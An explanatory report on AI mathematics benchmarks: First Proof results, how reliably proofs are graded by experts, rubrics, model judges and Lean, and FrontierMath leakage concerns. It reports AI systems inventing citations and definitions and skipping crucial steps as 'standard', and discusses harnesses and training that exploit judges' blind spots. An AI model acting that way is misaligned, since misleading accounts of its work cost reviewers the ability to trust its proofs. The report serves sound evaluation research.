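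Problem 9 also led to new mathematics. The task was to find a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a family of objects that the coefficients count. Three systems found correct interpretations, all different from one another and from the contributors' own.

### Human difficulty and AI difficulty

The effort that contributors reported spending on a problem barely matched how the systems did on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had worked on the question behind problem 6 for a total of four to five months, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the problem for $11. Guth spent about a third of two weeks' working time on problem 4, and no system solved it. Only problem 7, whose contributor and colleagues found a counterexample after a few hours, was easy for both people and the systems.

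Forecasts of the systems' success were also unreliable. The contributors of problem 8 gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction and a 40–50% chance of verifying it clearly. None of the four systems managed the verification. A single case can't refute a probability, but the weeks or months an expert spent on a problem are clearly a poor measure of the abilities of a system that solves it.

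### Missing credit and invented sources

Referees found missing or wrong references in six of ProofCouncil's nine proofs. On problem 1, they suspected that UCLA and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had drawn on published work by the mathematician Turetsky, which neither cited.

An invented source can leave a proof's conclusion unsupported, whereas missing credit is unfair to other mathematicians but leaves the proof intact. In problem 3, UCLA and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the papers they cited. Even a slightly weaker version of one of these lemmas would settle an open conjecture. In problem 10, Momus made up a definition and attributed it to a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting.

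Such citations often appeared at the hardest point of an argument. The referees repeatedly described proofs in which the AI worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and then skipped the crucial one as "standard". These proofs are slow to check because long, careful treatment of the easy parts doesn't indicate whether the difficult part is there.

### The third batch

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar process for October. The contributors' proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. The organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for 24 hours each. A few days later, 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University.

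Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately instead of using the four verdicts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that the correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and that a proof counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. A system that submitted nothing for a problem scored zero.

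| System | Developer | Main models | Proofs submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra, with models from Anthropic and Google | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Independent team | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 10 | 0 |

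First Proof (2026) put the cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil, $36 for GPT-6 Astra and about $2,000 for Humanize. ProofCouncil cost about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra for a net gain of two problems. The organisers worry that lack of access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

A harness doesn't always help, though. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. Even ProofCouncil failed a problem about geodesic boundaries that GPT-6 Astra solved. Jiang and colleagues ran another harness built on GPT-6 Astra on the same problem, without web access. It used about 83 million tokens but did not produce a proof that its own AI checker accepted.

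ProofCouncil was the only system to solve the problems on flow entropy and Tyurin mirrors, and it also solved one on "Darcy minimax" that GPT-6 Astra failed. Four of the five systems got full marks on two of the easier problems. Between them, ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra solved all ten problems.

### Penalising wrong proofs

The organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to hold back answers that were probably wrong. Suppose a proof is correct with probability *p*, and referees give 1 for a correct proof and −1 for a wrong one. The expected score from submitting is

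*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 1/2, so a system gets the highest average score by submitting a proof only when the proof is more likely right than wrong.

Siege was the only entrant to abstain, on five problems. Three of its five proofs were correct, compared with four of MerLean's ten. MerLean had more correct proofs, but a mathematician who had to read everything would find six failed proofs from MerLean and two from Siege. The headline totals don't penalize wrong proofs, so a developer who cares mostly about publicity still has a reason to submit everything.

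### Exposition, attribution and the open-weight entrant

Citations improved but were still a weakness. Referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Scoring citations separately reveals this weakness, which the second batch's grades could hide because a badly cited proof and a well-cited one with a small mathematical slip could both receive "minor revisions". The writing was also poor. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition, even though nearly all of them were correct.

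Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All ten of its proofs contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight models lag much further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where Epoch AI had measured a gap of about four months in May.

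The failure is clear, but the size of the lag is uncertain. The organisers did not run GPT-5.2 Pro on these problems, so the comparison with it relies on the reviewers' impressions. Kimi K3 was also tested in only one harness and might do better in a stronger one, as MerLean's result with GPT-6 Astra suggests.

### Did ProofCouncil solve six or seven problems in June?

The referees passed six of ProofCouncil's proofs in the second batch. But First Proof announced in October that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems, for a total of nine, which implies that it had solved seven in June. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's result as "six or seven".

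Problem 6 probably explains the difference. ProofCouncil returned nothing for it because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have produced an essentially flawless proof, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced one and ProofCouncil had done at least as well on every other problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry, so it is somewhat fair to make an allowance for ProofCouncil.

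Still, six is the better figure for a record of what happened, because no referee saw a seventh proof. The third batch also weakens the argument for seven, because it shows that a harness can fail on a problem that its main model solves. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem on geodesic boundaries, but ProofCouncil did not.

### What ten problems can show

A system's score on ten problems depends partly on which ten it happens to get. A confidence interval gives a rough idea of how much. If a system solves a share *q* of *n* problems, the 95% Wilson interval for its underlying success rate is

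[*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96. For GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten, this gives about 40% to 89%. For ProofCouncil's nine out of ten, it gives about 60% to 98%, and for Humanize's zero, 0% to 28%.

The intervals for ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra overlap heavily. Because both systems tried the same problems, comparing them problem by problem is more informative. Their results differed on four problems. ProofCouncil did better on three and GPT-6 Astra on one. If a coin toss had decided each of the four, a split at least as uneven as 3–1 would occur 10 times in 16. The third batch therefore gives little reason to think that ProofCouncil is generally better, although the size of its budget makes that likely.

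Ten problems can be enough to show a large difference between two systems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems that Humanize failed, and Humanize solved none that GPT-6 Astra failed. If a fair coin toss had decided which system solved each of these seven problems, the probability of the same system solving all seven would be 1/64.

Both calculations treat the problems as a random sample from a larger pool, but the organisers chose them for variety, from contributors they could reach, and limited them to questions with fairly short proofs. The intervals account for chance variation among problems of that kind and don't apply to problems whose proofs take 50 pages.

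### From the second batch to the third

OpenAI's entrant went from five correct proofs in June to seven in October, but this gain could easily be luck. Randomly splitting the 12 successes and eight failures from the two batches into two groups of ten would produce a difference of at least two successes about 65% of the time.

The tests also differed in ways that could affect the scores. Allowing human proofs of 12 pages instead of eight probably made the problems harder. Replacing a single editorial verdict with an average and a threshold could have raised or lowered scores. In the second batch, GPT-5.5 had failed all ten problems in trial runs before ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a closely related system, attempted them. Trial runs with other models would have let through a different set of problems.

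ProofCouncil's improvement is even harder to interpret, because its developers replaced its main model and changed the mix of other models it called. It probably benefited from better models, since GPT-6 Astra is newer than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and also did well alone. But the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better models rather than from changes to the harness or the problems.

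The fall in cost is clearer. OpenAI's entrant cost $117 for ten problems in June and $36 in October, and ProofCouncil's cost fell by about 40%. Costs still depend on the problems, but not on the referees or the pass mark.

Testing the newer systems on the June problems would be a more direct comparison, but First Proof published those problems with their solutions on 10 June. Jiang and colleagues ran their harness on both batches with web access turned off, but an AI model judged the proofs, so the results can't be compared with the referees' scores.

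### Why the batches are small

Reading the proofs is the main constraint. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that after the February challenge, the organisers found some AI solutions nearly impossible to check. The second batch had only 39 proofs, but each needed two or three referees, which meant 78 to 117 assessments by specialists in ten fields.

A larger batch would narrow the intervals slowly. With 40 problems, a system that solved 70% of them would have an interval of about 55% to 82%, roughly half as wide as with ten. The test would need 120 referees, at three per problem, and 40 new problems with complete human proofs, since First Proof publishes its problems after each test.

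Pooling several batches would spread this work over time, but the totals would be informative only if the rules and difficulty stayed roughly the same. First Proof plans another change for its fourth batch, in January 2027. Because Humanize did so badly, the organisers will test open-weight systems separately from the leading commercial ones to find out how the open-weight systems fail.

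## Studies of how reliably proofs can be graded

Specialists have time to mark only a limited number of proofs in a test like First Proof, so several groups have looked for methods that require less of their time. The main candidates are rubrics, model judges and formal proof. Researchers usually assess the first two by comparing the resulting marks with experts' marks, so the results depend on how reliable the experts are.

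### Why a proof is hard to mark

An answer key is little help in grading a proof because valid proofs of the same result can differ so much. First Proof showed that errors can be hard to spot in long calculations and misused citations. Graders must check the argument even when they know the result is true, since a true statement can have a false proof.

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBench*, give a short example from algebra. Take the numbers *a* + *b*√5, where *a* and *b* are rational, and let φ be a one-to-one map of this set onto itself that respects addition and multiplication. The solver has to show, among other things, that φ leaves every rational number unchanged. A flawed proof might run:

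1. φ(1) = 1.
2. Every positive whole number *n* is a sum of 1s, so φ(*n*) = *n*.
3. By extension, φ(*q*) = *q* for every rational number *q*.

Step 3 is true, but the earlier steps don't cover fractions. When OpenAI's o3-deep-research left this kind of gap, the human marker objected that the model had assumed φ(*q*) = *q* in order to prove it. The missing argument is short: if *q* = *m*/*n*, then *n*φ(*q*) = φ(*nq*) = φ(*m*) = *m*, so φ(*q*) = *m*/*n*.

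The marker gave the proof half marks, while all seven model judges in the study missed the circular step and several awarded full marks. Gonzalez and colleagues call the flaw fatal, which seems harsh for a gap that one line can fill. Under First Proof's rules, a referee might well have asked for minor revisions and passed the proof. Markers can therefore differ on whether they notice a flaw and on how many marks to deduct for it.

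### How often experts agree

In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), the team that later built ProofCouncil, had mathematicians write research-level problems in their own fields and mark the models' proofs themselves. The problem set is private and has since grown to 77 problems. The mathematicians see the proofs under labels such as "Answer A" and learn which model wrote which only after marking them all. They score each proof from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution) and answer eight yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the logic is faulty.

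To test these marks, several people independently marked answers to 43 of the questions, giving 144 pairs of marks. The marks were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%. Much of the agreement within one point could be due to chance, because two people choosing marks at random would differ by at most one point 62.5% of the time. A one-point difference can also matter, because it can separate an incomplete proof from a complete one, and the headline scores count only complete proofs.

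Markers agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Some disagreements arose because the second marker didn't know that a theorem the model cited exists. A problem's author is less likely to make that mistake, so the official marks may be more reliable than one would expect from these rates.

Experts also accept proofs they should reject. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, examined 20 competition proofs that human markers had accepted and GPT-5 had rejected. They judged that GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine, a minor error in another nine, and nothing of substance in two. They were testing their own method, so a neutral panel might have judged GPT-5's objections less favourably. The result also depends on which model checks the proofs. The much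 smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected 15 accepted proofs, and 13 of its objections were nonsense.

Expert marking is slow even below research level. The 48 markers for QEDBench spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 proofs of university mathematics, or roughly 45 minutes on each. For IMProofBench, markers may have no time to return to an old problem when a new model appears, so Schmitt and colleagues estimate the missing marks. They assume that the probability of mark *k* is proportional to

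exp[(θ − *b* − τ₁) + … + (θ − *b* − τₖ)],

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the problem's difficulty, and each τ adjusts how hard it is for that model to gain one more point. The missing mark is then the average that the formula predicts. This allows a fairer comparison between models that tried different problems, but an estimated mark can't record an unexpected success.

### Short questions as a substitute for reading

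Many IMProofBench problems come with follow-up questions that a program can mark. One problem asks for a formula for *N*(*g*), the number of "stable graphs" of genus *g* with three edges. Geometers use these graphs, which have whole-number labels, to classify curves. The follow-up questions ask for *N*(3), *N*(8) and *N*(10000), which are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276.

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated the first three values, 2, 9 and 21, and then claimed without justification that the formula was quadratic. It got credit for *N*(3) although its general argument was wrong. A quadratic through those values gives the wrong answer for *N*(8), 119, so the second question would expose the mistake. Well-chosen follow-up questions can expose some false proofs, but they can't show whether the solver proved a correct formula or guessed it from data.

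On the 45 problems with both short-answer marks and experts' marks, the correlation was 0.51. Squaring this gives 0.26, so the short-answer marks account for only about a quarter of the variation in the experts' marks.

The first version of *IMProofBench* had 39 problems, and GPT-5 did best, completely solving 22% of them. On the 77-problem version, GPT-5.4 solved 49%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%. Because the problems changed, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, IMProofBench has no difficulty filter, so its scores don't start artificially low.

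### Marking by rubric

A rubric breaks grading into smaller decisions. OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for open-ended tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Forty-five scientists wrote the tasks, each expected to take a researcher at least three to five hours, and at least two other specialists reviewed each one. OpenAI published 60 of the tasks and kept the rest as a holdout set.

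Each task has a ten-point rubric, and an answer that scores at least seven counts as a success. GPT-5 reads the answer and the rubric and returns the total score.

One chemistry task asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye affects its properties. The rubric gives one point each for interpreting the dye's magnetic resonance signals, light absorption and electrochemistry. A solver could get all three wrong and still pass with seven points. In a physics task about waves in a plasma, the rubric gives one point for keeping only two terms of an infinite sum. The question permits this simplification, but a judge who read the rubric literally would deduct a point from a solver who kept more terms.

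Partial credit is especially misleading for proofs, where one false step can leave the theorem unproved. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent on 51 published results in applied mathematics, with 331 hidden checkpoints as the rubric. The agent's overall score was 75.16, but it completed only 20 of the 51 proofs (39%). The overall score is useful to a mathematician who wants a draft to repair, and the completion rate is useful to someone who wants to rely on the theorem.

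When FrontierScience launched, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for the best score on the research tasks, at 25%. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on a companion set of short-answer questions in the style of science olympiads. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Contributors had discarded or rewritten tasks on which OpenAI's internal models did well, which probably lowered OpenAI's scores more than its rivals'.

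Wang and colleagues report that model and human marks did not meaningfully differ when both used the rubrics. But they acknowledge that grading with a rubric is less objective than checking a single number and depends on the judge's ability. They also had no specialists attempt the tasks, so nobody knows what score a good researcher would get.

### Model judges against human markers

QEDBench directly tests how well judges grade proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues took 272 problems from textbooks and university exams, reworded them, and had five AI models write proofs. Human experts and seven model judges then marked the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. The problems weren't commissioned, and solutions to many were already online, but they can still be used to test whether a judge notices a bad proof.

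The table compares three of the judges with the human markers, who passed 67.7% of the proofs. The approximate figures are calculated from the other percentages.

| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | Share of failed proofs that it passed | Share of passed proofs that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

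In the last two columns, "failed" and "passed" refer to the human markers' decisions. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human pass rate, partly because its mistakes offset each other. Out of 100 proofs, it would wrongly pass about 13 and wrongly fail about eight. A judge can give a group of models nearly the right average score even if it is often wrong about individual proofs.

*GTBench* (2026) found something similar in graduate-level graph theory. A model judge accepted 82% of GPT-5's proofs and human experts accepted 81%. Across the models tested, however, the agreement between the judge and individual experts was only moderate to substantial. The study measured it with Cohen's kappa,

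κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. The values ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means that judge and expert agree 75% of the time.

#### What the judges missed

Some of the grading failures in QEDBench involved proofs that stopped early. One answer restated the theorem, outlined a plan to prove both directions, and broke off mid-word. Five judges scored it between 0.5 and 0.75. Another proof depended on a false upper bound for the number of connected pieces of a graph. The judges criticized the text as incomplete but did not identify the false bound.

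AI judges could also be too harsh. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked proofs about 0.15 below the human experts, who accepted standard steps without a full derivation. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick marked proofs 0.36 too high. Telling a judge to be stricter would improve grading in combinatorics but worsen it in complex analysis.

Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a different rubric, which told judges to penalise proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them. The human markers had not used this rubric, so a judge that followed it should have agreed with them less. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the human marks fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The judge may have largely ignored the new instructions, or few proofs may have used such theorems.

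The test may have understated how well the judges can grade. They had to give a mark before explaining it, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had no chance to work through the proof first. Their explanations may also have been justifications for a mark they had already given.

### Reading the same proof several times

Asking a judge to read a proof several times can help, depending on how the tester combines the verdicts. Suppose a judge has a 30% chance of spotting an error on each independent reading. In five readings, the judge has an 83% chance of spotting it at least once, but only a 16% chance of spotting it three or more times. A majority vote would therefore usually pass the proof, even though at least one reading had probably found the error.

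Huang and colleagues' "pessimistic verification" rejects a proof if any reading reports an error. In their tests with competition problems, it caught more errors as they added readings, while majority voting made almost no difference. Adding readings also produces more false alarms. If each reading has a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, five independent readings will reject it about 23% of the time.

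*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with a way of dividing up the proof. A model rewrites the proof as a series of small blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. It then checks each block separately, taking the results of earlier blocks as given, and a final step determines which objections are serious.

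In one proof, an early block showed only that a set cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later step treated this as showing that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The mismatch is much easier to notice when the judge reads the two statements together than when several pages separate them.

### FirstProofGradingBench

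Barkallah and colleagues, who included First Proof's Mohammed Abouzaid, then tried their method on proofs from *First Proof Second Batch*, whose referees had explained the errors they found. They left out Momus, whose proofs contained too many errors, and kept a proof from the other three systems only if its referees had all found it essentially flawless or had all wanted major revisions. This left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 separate errors.

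The judge, GPT-5.5, could search the web but not GitHub or First Proof's website, and the researchers checked which sites it visited. To get credit for finding an error, it had to explain what was wrong as well as where. The table shows the share of the errors that the referees had identified that GPT-5.5 also found (recall) and the share of its objections that matched one of those errors (precision).

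| Method, one run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole proof | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Checking block by block | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Of the 24 errors, the judge that read the whole proof found roughly 13 and the block method found roughly 16, a difference of only about three errors. Repeated runs raised the block method's recall to 0.71 but hardly helped the whole-proof judge, which suggests that judge kept missing the same errors.

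The choice of proofs makes the task easier than real refereeing. The test includes all 13 of the three systems' proofs that failed in First Proof's final verdicts, but only three of the 16 that passed. The omitted proofs include all 11 that needed minor revisions, which are closest to the pass mark and probably the hardest to classify. Three sound proofs are also too few to show much about how often the judge would reject good work.

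GPT-5.5 also condensed the referees' reports into the list of 24 errors and determined whether the judge's objections matched that list. The list is based on the referees' human judgement, but a second group of people should check the matches before anyone relies heavily on a difference of three errors.

Longer documents are harder to grade. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific mistake. After eight runs with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors. They also produced several objections per paper that matched none of the corrections, although some may have been real mistakes that the authors hadn't reported.

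### Can model judges replace referees?

The argument for replacing human graders with models is strongest where human graders disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), participants with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two participants preferred the same report 58% of the time on average, while a model judge agreed with an individual participant 68% of the time. However, the comparison covered only ten pairs, and which report is better is partly a matter of taste, unlike the correctness of a proof. If one referee finds a real error in a proof, that should outweigh the judgment of any number of referees who missed it.

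*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive open-weight judges matched leading models on pass-or-fail decisions at 1–10% of the cost. No judge was consistently best across samples and benchmarks.

Better procedures also make grading more reliable. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a system that guides an AI agent in marking research-level proofs and computer code. It cut the number of wrongly accepted written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. On code, the agent's agreement with human markers rose from 54.2% to 63.3%, but they still disagreed on more than a third of the verdicts.

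How far a reader can trust a pass depends on how many of the submitted proofs are sound. If this share is *s*, and the judge passes a share *L* of bad proofs and fails a share *H* of good ones, the share of bad proofs among those it passes is

(1 − *s*)*L* / [(1 − *s*)*L* + *s*(1 − *H*)].

In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of unsound proofs (*L*) and failed 9% of sound ones (*H*). At those rates, about 17% of the proofs it passes are unsound if two-thirds of all the proofs are sound, as in that study. The share rises to 35% if 17 of 39 are sound, as in First Proof's second batch, and to 79% if only one in ten is. Newer judges probably have better rates, but research proofs are also harder to check than coursework. The same judge's passes will be least reliable on the hardest problems, where reliable grading would be most useful.

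#### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the solver's. But models are trained on similar text, so a judge may accept the same false step that the solver did. Schmitt and colleagues saw different models independently take the same invalid shortcut, so the models seemed to confirm one another's work.

QEDBench gives an example in which solvers and judges shared an assumption. The task was to prove a theorem about cutting graphs into pieces, including infinite graphs. GPT-5 Pro and other solvers assumed that the graph was finite, and their proofs relied on this assumption. A human marker penalised the proofs for not covering infinite graphs. GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave full marks, so using judges from three companies did not catch the error.

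If two judges each pass 38% of bad proofs independently, both will pass only about 14%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the figure stays at 38%. To find out which case applies, a tester has to compare the judges' verdicts with experts' verdicts on proofs that contain real errors. Counting how often the judges agree isn't enough, because they would also agree often if both were excellent.

The risk of accepting a flawed proof grows when a harness writes many proofs and submits the one its judge rates highest. The judge rejects proofs with obvious errors but keeps those whose errors it can't detect. Training a system to score well with a judge also rewards errors the judge can't detect. Barkallah and colleagues describe earlier work in which a judge repeatedly accepted proofs that shared the same basic mistake. The researchers in that work tried to prevent this by having a model check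 individual lemmas without seeing the rest of the proof.

On present evidence, a model judge is more useful as a first reader than as a replacement for the referee. If the judge quotes the passage it disputes, a specialist can check the objection quickly, and it may well point to an error the specialist would have missed. The specialist is saved much less work if the judge passes a proof, because somebody still has to look for errors the judge missed.

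### What a Lean check guarantees

Formal proof avoids the problem of persuasive but faulty arguments. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step, so confident wording or a phrase such as "by a standard argument" cannot substitute for a missing step.

Formal proofs are also cheap to produce once the problem is in Lean. Vals AI's *ProofBench* tests whether models can prove advanced undergraduate and graduate theorems in Lean. According to Epoch AI, the private set has 100 problems, and models get up to 40 turns on each, with tools for searching Lean's mathematical library. A proof either passes the checker or scores zero. By 29 October 2026, four models had reached 100%. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, needed less than six minutes and $0.56 per problem.

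The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from the problem the author had in mind. Suppose an author wants a proof that one quantity, *a*, is never smaller than another, *b*, and writes this as *a* − *b* ≥ 0. Lean will accept the following:

```lean
theorem never_smaller (a b : Nat) : a - b ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and the theorem is trivially true. With ordinary subtraction, it would mean that *a* is at least as large as *b* for all natural numbers, which is false. The proof is correct, but the translation into Lean is not what the author meant, and the checker cannot detect that.

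Missing conditions and contradictory assumptions can cause the same problem. If no object satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about such objects. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, therefore treat translation into a formal language as a separate task that needs its own review. They point out that a translation can be grammatical and provable yet change the original's meaning.

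The formalisation leaderboard on Lean's website divides the work in this way, with people reviewing each new problem statement and software checking the solutions. Reading a statement usually takes far less time than refereeing a proof. But problems on the leaderboard are meant to need at most a page or so of new definitions, and a problem from a less developed area may need many more. A mistake in any of these definitions can change what the theorem means. Barkallah and colleagues note that formalising research mathematics has taken experts months or years, although most of that effort went into full projects rather than single lemmas.

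Some commissioned problems have no natural formal version. For example, problem 9 in First Proof's second batch asked for a combinatorial interpretation. Lean could check that a proposed family of objects had the right size, but a mathematician would still have to judge whether the family was a real interpretation or just a complicated restatement of the original formula.

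## How problem sets leak and how quickly they are solved

A model's score on a set of commissioned problems can rise because the model has improved or because it has already been exposed to the problems. FrontierMath is the best-documented case of this concern. OpenAI paid for the problems and could see most of the solutions, and its models have often held the record score.

### Why a score rises

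Leaks through publication are the easiest to detect. A model that has learned a published test may recite it, as ERNIE did with HumanEval, or score much higher on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty.

A company that receives a secret problem during testing gets the question without the answer key. Its staff could still solve the problem or train a later model on the best attempts. Only the company's records would show this directly, but an outsider could look for indirect evidence by sending the company half of a set, waiting for its next model, and checking whether that model did better on that half than on the other.

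Some developers have the problems and answers because they paid for them. Testers can compare the scores of a developer's model on those problems with its scores on a holdout set.

Training on similar problems is harder to catch. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, has pointed out that a company might happen to buy a training environment (a set of practice tasks with automatic marking) that closely resembles a hidden test. Changing the numbers in a problem would expose a memorised answer, but a model that had practised on many similar problems would solve the new version too. A large gain on one test, with little gain on others that need the same skill, would be better evidence of such training.

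Leaks through search are easier to trace, since a tester can usually see which pages a model opened. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers while they work on FrontierMath. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI reported that the problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination by earlier literature as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. The preprint case falls somewhere in between, and a tester who marks only the final answer can't tell where.

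A model that has really improved should also solve altered versions of a problem and do well on other kinds of test. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that after GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, which the model also solved. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of Tier 4, also proved seven of First Proof's ten new problems in October.

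### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath's contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email their problems or write them in online editors such as Overleaf. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by one of Epoch AI's contractors, most contributors seem to have believed that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

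The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated 20 December 2024, included thanks to the company for its support. OpenAI unveiled its o3 model the same day with a FrontierMath score of about 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that the funding became public only when o3 set that record. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, had apologised by 21 January 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered the dispute.

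Besiroglu conceded most of the complaint in a reply to the post. The contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing who was paying or that the funder could see much of the data. Epoch AI had told only some mathematicians that an AI laboratory was providing money, and it had not named the laboratory. Besiroglu said that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal.

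Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for an unfinished holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else. It had asked to name OpenAI before the November launch and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The agreement had not barred it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

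Nobody outside OpenAI had checked the 25% score because the holdout set was unfinished. Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer believed that the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about internal results, but he would not vouch for the score before an independent test.

OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several readers urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted this would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the promise and companies often don't notice that they are training on particular data. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3.

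McAleese's wording matters because a company can benefit from a test without training on it. It could try a hundred small variations of a model, run each on FrontierMath, and keep the training methods that produced the best scores. OpenAI could do this whenever it liked, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch AI to test their finished models. One commenter thought that some contributors had probably hoped to provide a warning of dangerous abilities but had instead given OpenAI a target to optimise. Others thought the public benefit of knowing what models can do outweighed this.

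### Scores on problems OpenAI could and couldn't see

OpenAI's access meant it could have trained on the problems, but it is not evidence that the company did. The holdout sets allow a partial check. By early 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, which OpenAI also funded, it had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI shared neither for the other 20.

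Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the breakdown for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI published similar figures for two later models. All these figures come from version 1, before the June 2026 corrections.

| Model | Set | Solved, OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, OpenAI did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
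| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

A model that had learned the solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI could see than on the rest. In Tier 4, models did worse on them every time. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was no evidence of overfitting, that is, no evidence that the model was too closely adapted to the problems OpenAI held.

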